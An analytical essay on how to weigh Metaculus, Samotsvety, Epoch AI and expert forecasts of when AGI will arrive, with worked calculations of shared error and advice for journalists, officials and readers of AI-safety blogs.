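Eli Lifland gave his reasons for putting little weight on Metaculus's AI forecasts in 2022. The site's incentives favoured very shallow forecasts on a great many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting on AI there had done as much work as reading Joe Carlsmith's long report on the danger from power-seeking AI. Anyone could join, too, whereas he wanted forecasts from a group chosen for its record. When he ranked the sources he would defer to on AI risk, he put individuals with good judgement and a lot of time spent on the problem first, naming Cotra and Carlsmith. His own group, Samotsvety, came next, then superforecasters. (He admitted that he might be biased about the order of those two.)

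Shallow forecasts do less harm to a crowd than one might expect, because careless mistakes cancel out if they are unrelated. A Metaculus employee tested whether small groups of the best forecasters would beat the whole crowd. For each resolved yes-or-no question, the employee picked the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best records among those who had answered it. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, these groups did worse on average than the whole crowd. On questions with more than 200, they never beat even the combined forecast of everyone else.

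On short-range questions, though, useful facts are often scattered among many people, and a large crowd's forecast combines them. Most of what anyone knows about AGI dates is in a few long reports or known only to people who work with the newest systems. A forecaster in a hurry is also likely to enter a familiar date, and when many forecasters do this, their errors don't cancel out. Lifland's complaint is therefore stronger for AGI than for the questions in the test.

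Some LessWrong users go further and would trust one specialist with a detailed model of how AGI might be built over any number of good forecasters who lack such a model. Cotra has written that she defers heavily on AGI dates to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and the AI-safety group Redwood Research. They understand the arguments she considers most important as deeply as she does, and have much more practical experience with the newest systems.

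An explicit model helps an outsider, who can see which assumption produces the date and ask what happens if it changes. But specialists' dates can change quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of his team, gave an even chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. Lifland and colleagues report that three months later the whole team had moved to 2027 because of METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. That estimate was uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The team may well have been right to move, but a reader who adopted its date in August would have held one that the team had abandoned by November.

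An outsider also has to choose which specialists to follow, and Ege Erdil, who also has an explicit view, gives a much later date. Choosing superforecasters instead doesn't avoid the problem, since *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI or to distant dates.

### Epoch AI's 0.23

In Epoch AI's January 2023 review of AGI timelines, eight staff members weighted five judgement-based forecasts, including Metaculus's, by how likely they thought each was to be well calibrated. Epoch then averaged the weights.

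| Forecast | Average weight | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 0.08 | 2059 |

Staff members' weights for Metaculus ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, and Epoch warned readers not to take the numbers as exact credences. Because the weights have to add up to one, 0.23 is Metaculus's share of the trust that Epoch divided among these five sources. It doesn't follow that a reader should move 23% of the way towards the median.

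Epoch's combined forecast gave a 57% chance of AGI by 2050. Dropping Metaculus and scaling up the other weights changes that to 55%. The Metaculus median hardly affects the result because the other heavily weighted sources give nearly the same date.

That could mean that several good sources agree, or that Epoch counted one source several times. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus. A commenter on the review pointed out that Cotra and Karnofsky influence each other through conversation, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasters already take Cotra's biological-anchors report into account. The commenter saw a "severe echo chamber effect" and preferred to give more weight to methods that don't rely on current opinion. One such method in the review starts from how rarely ambitious research programmes succeed, adjusts for the effort spent on AI so far, and gives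 only an 11% chance of AGI by 2050.

The commenter was right about the overlap, but the remedy discards too much evidence. A method based only on the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet leaves out everything AI systems have done short of it, which by late 2026 is a great deal.

### One reader's arithmetic

These disagreements are largely about the size of the error that the whole pool shares. People who trust the median think this error is a few years, while those who dismiss the median think it is enormous. The following illustration shows how much the size of this error matters.

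Hugo expects AGI in 2050, with a standard deviation of 15 years. The Metaculus median is 2033 (its value in autumn 2025), and it comes from 1,800 people whose individual dates scatter with a standard deviation of 12 years. Assume that Hugo formed his estimate without help from the pool or anything its members read, that all the errors follow bell curves, and that the median behaves like an average. If s is the shared error in years, Hugo should move this fraction of the way from his own date to the crowd's:

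15² / (15² + s² + 12²/1,800)

| Shared error | How far Hugo moves | His new date | His new standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | almost 100% | 2033 | 0.3 years |
| 5 years | 90% | 2035 | 4.7 years |
| 10 years | 69% | 2038 | 8.3 years |
| 20 years | 36% | 2044 | 12.0 years |
| 40 years | 12% | 2048 | 14.0 years |

The number of forecasters appears only in the last term of the formula, which is 0.08, whereas s² is 100 with a shared error of ten years. If 20 people had answered instead of 1,800, Hugo's new date would be about three months later. Doubling the shared error to 20 years would make it almost six years later. The size of the crowd, which news stories often quote, is therefore nearly irrelevant once the crowd has a few dozen members.

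Now Hugo finds a second forecast, also for 2033 and also with a shared error of ten years. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the forecasts lowers the error variance from 100 to 90, and his date moves only about 0.4 years from 2038. If the errors are independent, the variance falls to 50 and his date moves about two years.

Suppose Hugo got his 2050 estimate partly from essays that the pool also read, so that his error and the median's have a correlation of 0.5. He should then move 86% of the way to the median instead of 69%, because his estimate is partly a noisier version of the crowd's. But the overlap mostly affects how confident he should be in the answer, which now has a standard deviation of 9.8 years instead of 8.3.

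The bell curves have two problems. They leave Hugo with a 6% chance that AGI arrived before 2027, and they make him equally confident whether the crowd's date is 17 years from his own or identical to it, although a large disagreement should make him wonder whether somebody is badly wrong. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) prefers a broad distribution when experts persistently disagree, and suggests that a simple blend of three experts' curves would be a decent one. An equal blend of Hugo's curve and the crowd's, with a ten-year shared error, has an average date of 2041 and a standard deviation of about 15 years. Blending makes sense for someone who thinks one of the two is right but can't tell which. Since nobody knows the shared error, Hugo would be wise to take his date from the formula but keep his range closer to the blend's.

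### How large could the shared error be?

The crowd's own range is a starting point. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters collectively gave a 50% chance that general AI would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036. On a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about six years. A year earlier, the range was October 2028 to June 2045, which implies about twelve years. These standard deviations are more likely to be too small than too large, because the crowd was overconfident on older AI questions.

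The median's past movements suggest that it can miss by much more. Ord cites a graph by 80,000 Hours in which the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. Five years of that drop came from time passing, so the forecast date moved about 40 years earlier. If the newer date is roughly right, the earlier crowd was wrong by decades, and nearly all in the same direction. The error should shrink over time if AGI really is getting closer.

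The gap between two groups' answers to the same question also sets a minimum error. If their dates are 26 years apart, at least one group is wrong by 13 years or more. Metaculus and the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are about 26 years apart, after allowing for the chance the panel gives that AGI won't arrive this century. But the panel answered a harder question, so the minimum doesn't apply. It would apply if the institute put Metaculus's exact wording to its panel.

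Agreement between groups can't set a limit on how wrong their forecasts could be, because they can all make the same mistake, as Todd found they had with recent AI progress. Good scores on short-run questions help to limit the error about how fast AI is improving, but not about how far it still has to go to reach AGI.

A shared error between 10 and 20 years seems reasonable on this evidence, so Hugo should move between about a third and two-thirds of the way. For the same shared errors, someone with a much vaguer estimate, with a standard deviation of 25 years, should move between 61% and 86% of the way, which puts numbers on the argument about the newspaper column.

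### Rules for three readers

Four rules follow for someone who doesn't want to do the calculation:

- Count sources that share people, essays or data as one witness.
- Ask what you have already absorbed from the pool and its sources.
- Read the whole distribution as well as the median.
- Treat a change in the median separately from its level.

If a pool's median is always five years too early, the change between its old and new dates is unaffected. A change can therefore be informative even to someone who distrusts the dates themselves. But the new date replaces the old one and isn't separate evidence. Suppose Hugo moved from 2050 to 2038 when the median was 2033, and the median then falls to November 2030. If he redoes the calculation from 2050, he gets late 2036. If he starts from 2038 and treats the new median as fresh evidence, he gets early 2035, because he has counted the same people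 twice.

#### A journalist

A journalist might have an interview with one of the people behind "AI 2027", the Metaculus median, a date from Manifold and a forecast by Samotsvety, all in agreement. Their members and reading overlap so much that they are much closer to one source than four, so the article needs an outside source, such as the expert panel. What the article has already told its readers matters more here than what the journalist has absorbed. If the interview comes first, the article can't then present the median as independent confirmation of it. The article should also explain in its main text who the forecasters are, as the commenter in *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* asked.

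Ord warns that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the prediction has failed. A commenter on his essay proposed giving the median and both quartiles, as American universities do for the test scores of the students they admit. Another thought three numbers would only confuse most of their friends. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. A journalist describing the October 2026 Metaculus forecast could write that the crowd gives AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving before April 2028 and the same chance of arriving after October 2036. That is a line longer than just giving "2030", but much harder to misread.

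The change over the year makes a better story than the date, but the median doesn't show how unevenly the forecasts moved. Between the autumn of 2025 and October 2026, the median moved two years and seven months earlier, the lower quartile less than seven months, and the upper quartile more than eight and a half years. The crowd mostly stopped expecting AGI to arrive as late as the 2040s, while its expectations for the next two years rose only a little. A good reporter would ask whether the people who used to forecast the 2040s changed their minds or stopped visiting the page.

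#### A ministry official

An official who has never followed the debate has absorbed little of it, so the median should move them a long way. The bigger danger is that they count the same forecast more than once. Their briefing pack may contain a think-tank report, a consultant's slide and a newspaper article that all take their date from Metaculus. Checking the footnotes would reveal the shared source.

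Ord says officials can misuse a wide range by picking the date that suits them, because experts consider it credible, or by waiting until the uncertainty goes away, when only crude responses are left. He compares the first mistake to that of a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Planning for the most likely period is no better. On Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord presents it, transformative AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still, so a plan for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

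Reading the whole distribution can also make the dispute over Metaculus less important. If we exclude dates that have already passed, Hugo's own view gives a 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, which rises to 19% if he allows for a 20-year shared error in the median and 34% if he allows for a ten-year error. Even an official who thoroughly distrusts the crowd ends up with odds close to the volcano's. Whether to prepare at all therefore doesn't depend much on who is right about Metaculus, although how much to spend may.

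For the same reason, an official shouldn't rewrite a plan whenever the median moves by a few months. A large change in the whole curve is a good reason to bring the next review forward and find out what caused the shift.

#### A reader of AI-safety blogs

Treating the median as confirmation is most misleading for someone who reads these blogs every week. Suppose their own date and the median are both 2031, and the errors in both have a standard deviation of ten years. If the errors were independent, the agreement would cut the reader's standard deviation to 7.1 years. With a correlation of 0.9, it would fall only to 9.7. The date stays at 2031 in both cases, so a reader who wrongly assumes independence will feel surer without noticing the mistake.

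Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, worried that people were treating one another's dates as independent when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". To check this, Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, asked 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano came next.

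The answers varied more than Clarke had expected, and fewer people than expected relied on Metaculus. But the respondents had volunteered, and claiming to have one's own view is flattering. Some of the people named less often probably defer to those named more often, and these chains of deference can be long. Cotra, for example, now defers to Greenblatt and his colleagues, so anyone who still defers to Cotra is indirectly relying on them.

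Checking the arguments doesn't always break such a chain. One commenter on Clarke's earlier post observed that people who hear a date with technical reasons may think they are responding to the reasons when they are really deferring to the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. Clarke advises people to say whom they are deferring to and how, for example "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", instead of announcing "median 2040".

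The reactions to METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic show how quickly one source can look like many. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected them. The AI Futures Project moved its dates, Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. A blog reader could easily update on METR's report, then on each of these reactions, then on Mowshowitz's summary, and then on the Metaculus median when it moved. The experts examined the report before they reacted, so their agreement adds some evidence, but far less than four separate discoveries would.

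The median is most useful to this reader when it disagrees with the blogs. If the people they follow all move their forecasts to 2027 and the Metaculus date doesn't change, the reader has reason to look for what the Metaculus forecasters doubt.

### What Metaculus could change, and at what cost

To hide the AGI median from forecasters permanently, Metaculus would have to hide it from everyone, because forecasters read newspapers. The public would lose the figure that makes the question useful, and forecasters would lose a check on careless answers. Showing the median only to people who have already entered a forecast, as Estimize does, would have smaller drawbacks. Some people would enter a careless number just to see the median, and many would already know the date from the press. Even so, Metaculus could save everyone's first answer and publish the median of those answers next to the usual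 one.

Forecasters can do part of this themselves. One commenter on Ord's essay states probabilities close to the view they held before deferring to anyone, to avoid setting off a cascade. After deferring, their distribution is a bit wider and its median is later. Metaculus could ask for both forecasts, though having to set twice as many sliders would put some people off.

Recruited panels reduce self-selection, but someone has to choose the members, persuade them to take part and wait for the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, gave its AGI dates half a year before METR's November estimate. Organisers can also introduce a shared error through the question. A critic of an earlier survey by the institute complained that it offered three scenarios for 2030 and that even the slowest described something close to AGI. If that is fair, a more varied panel wouldn't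 have helped, because everyone would have faced the same options.

The case for weighting forecasters by their record is stronger than the test of small select groups suggests. Across all yes-or-no questions, Metaculus's record-weighted forecast, which also pushes probabilities towards 0% or 100%, was only slightly more accurate than the community's. But on the 13 older AI questions with a forecast from a year ahead, its Brier score was 0.107, against the community's 0.254. Thirteen questions are too few to settle the matter, but the difference is large enough to justify publishing a record-weighted AGI date as well.

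Weighting by effort is riskier. Metaculus can't observe how hard someone has thought, and if it counted time on the page or comment length, people would inflate both. Lifland's standard, work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report, is more sensible, but the people who have read that report are disproportionately from the AI-safety community. Giving them more weight could make the typical forecast better informed but also increase the shared error.

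The least disruptive reform would be to publish who the forecasters are, at least in aggregate. Some would object to questions about their backgrounds, others would misreport their affiliations, and in a small group the figures could identify people. Samotsvety has already tried this. When Lifland published the group's forecasts in 2022, he gave separate figures for the five of its eleven forecasters who hadn't been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined. The whole group put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%, and those five put it at 26%. For AGI by 2100, the whole group said 73% and the five said 77%. They differed much more on the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century, which the whole group put at 25% and the five at 14%. Five people are a tiny sample, and they had worked alongside the others, but the comparison required only one extra column in a table.
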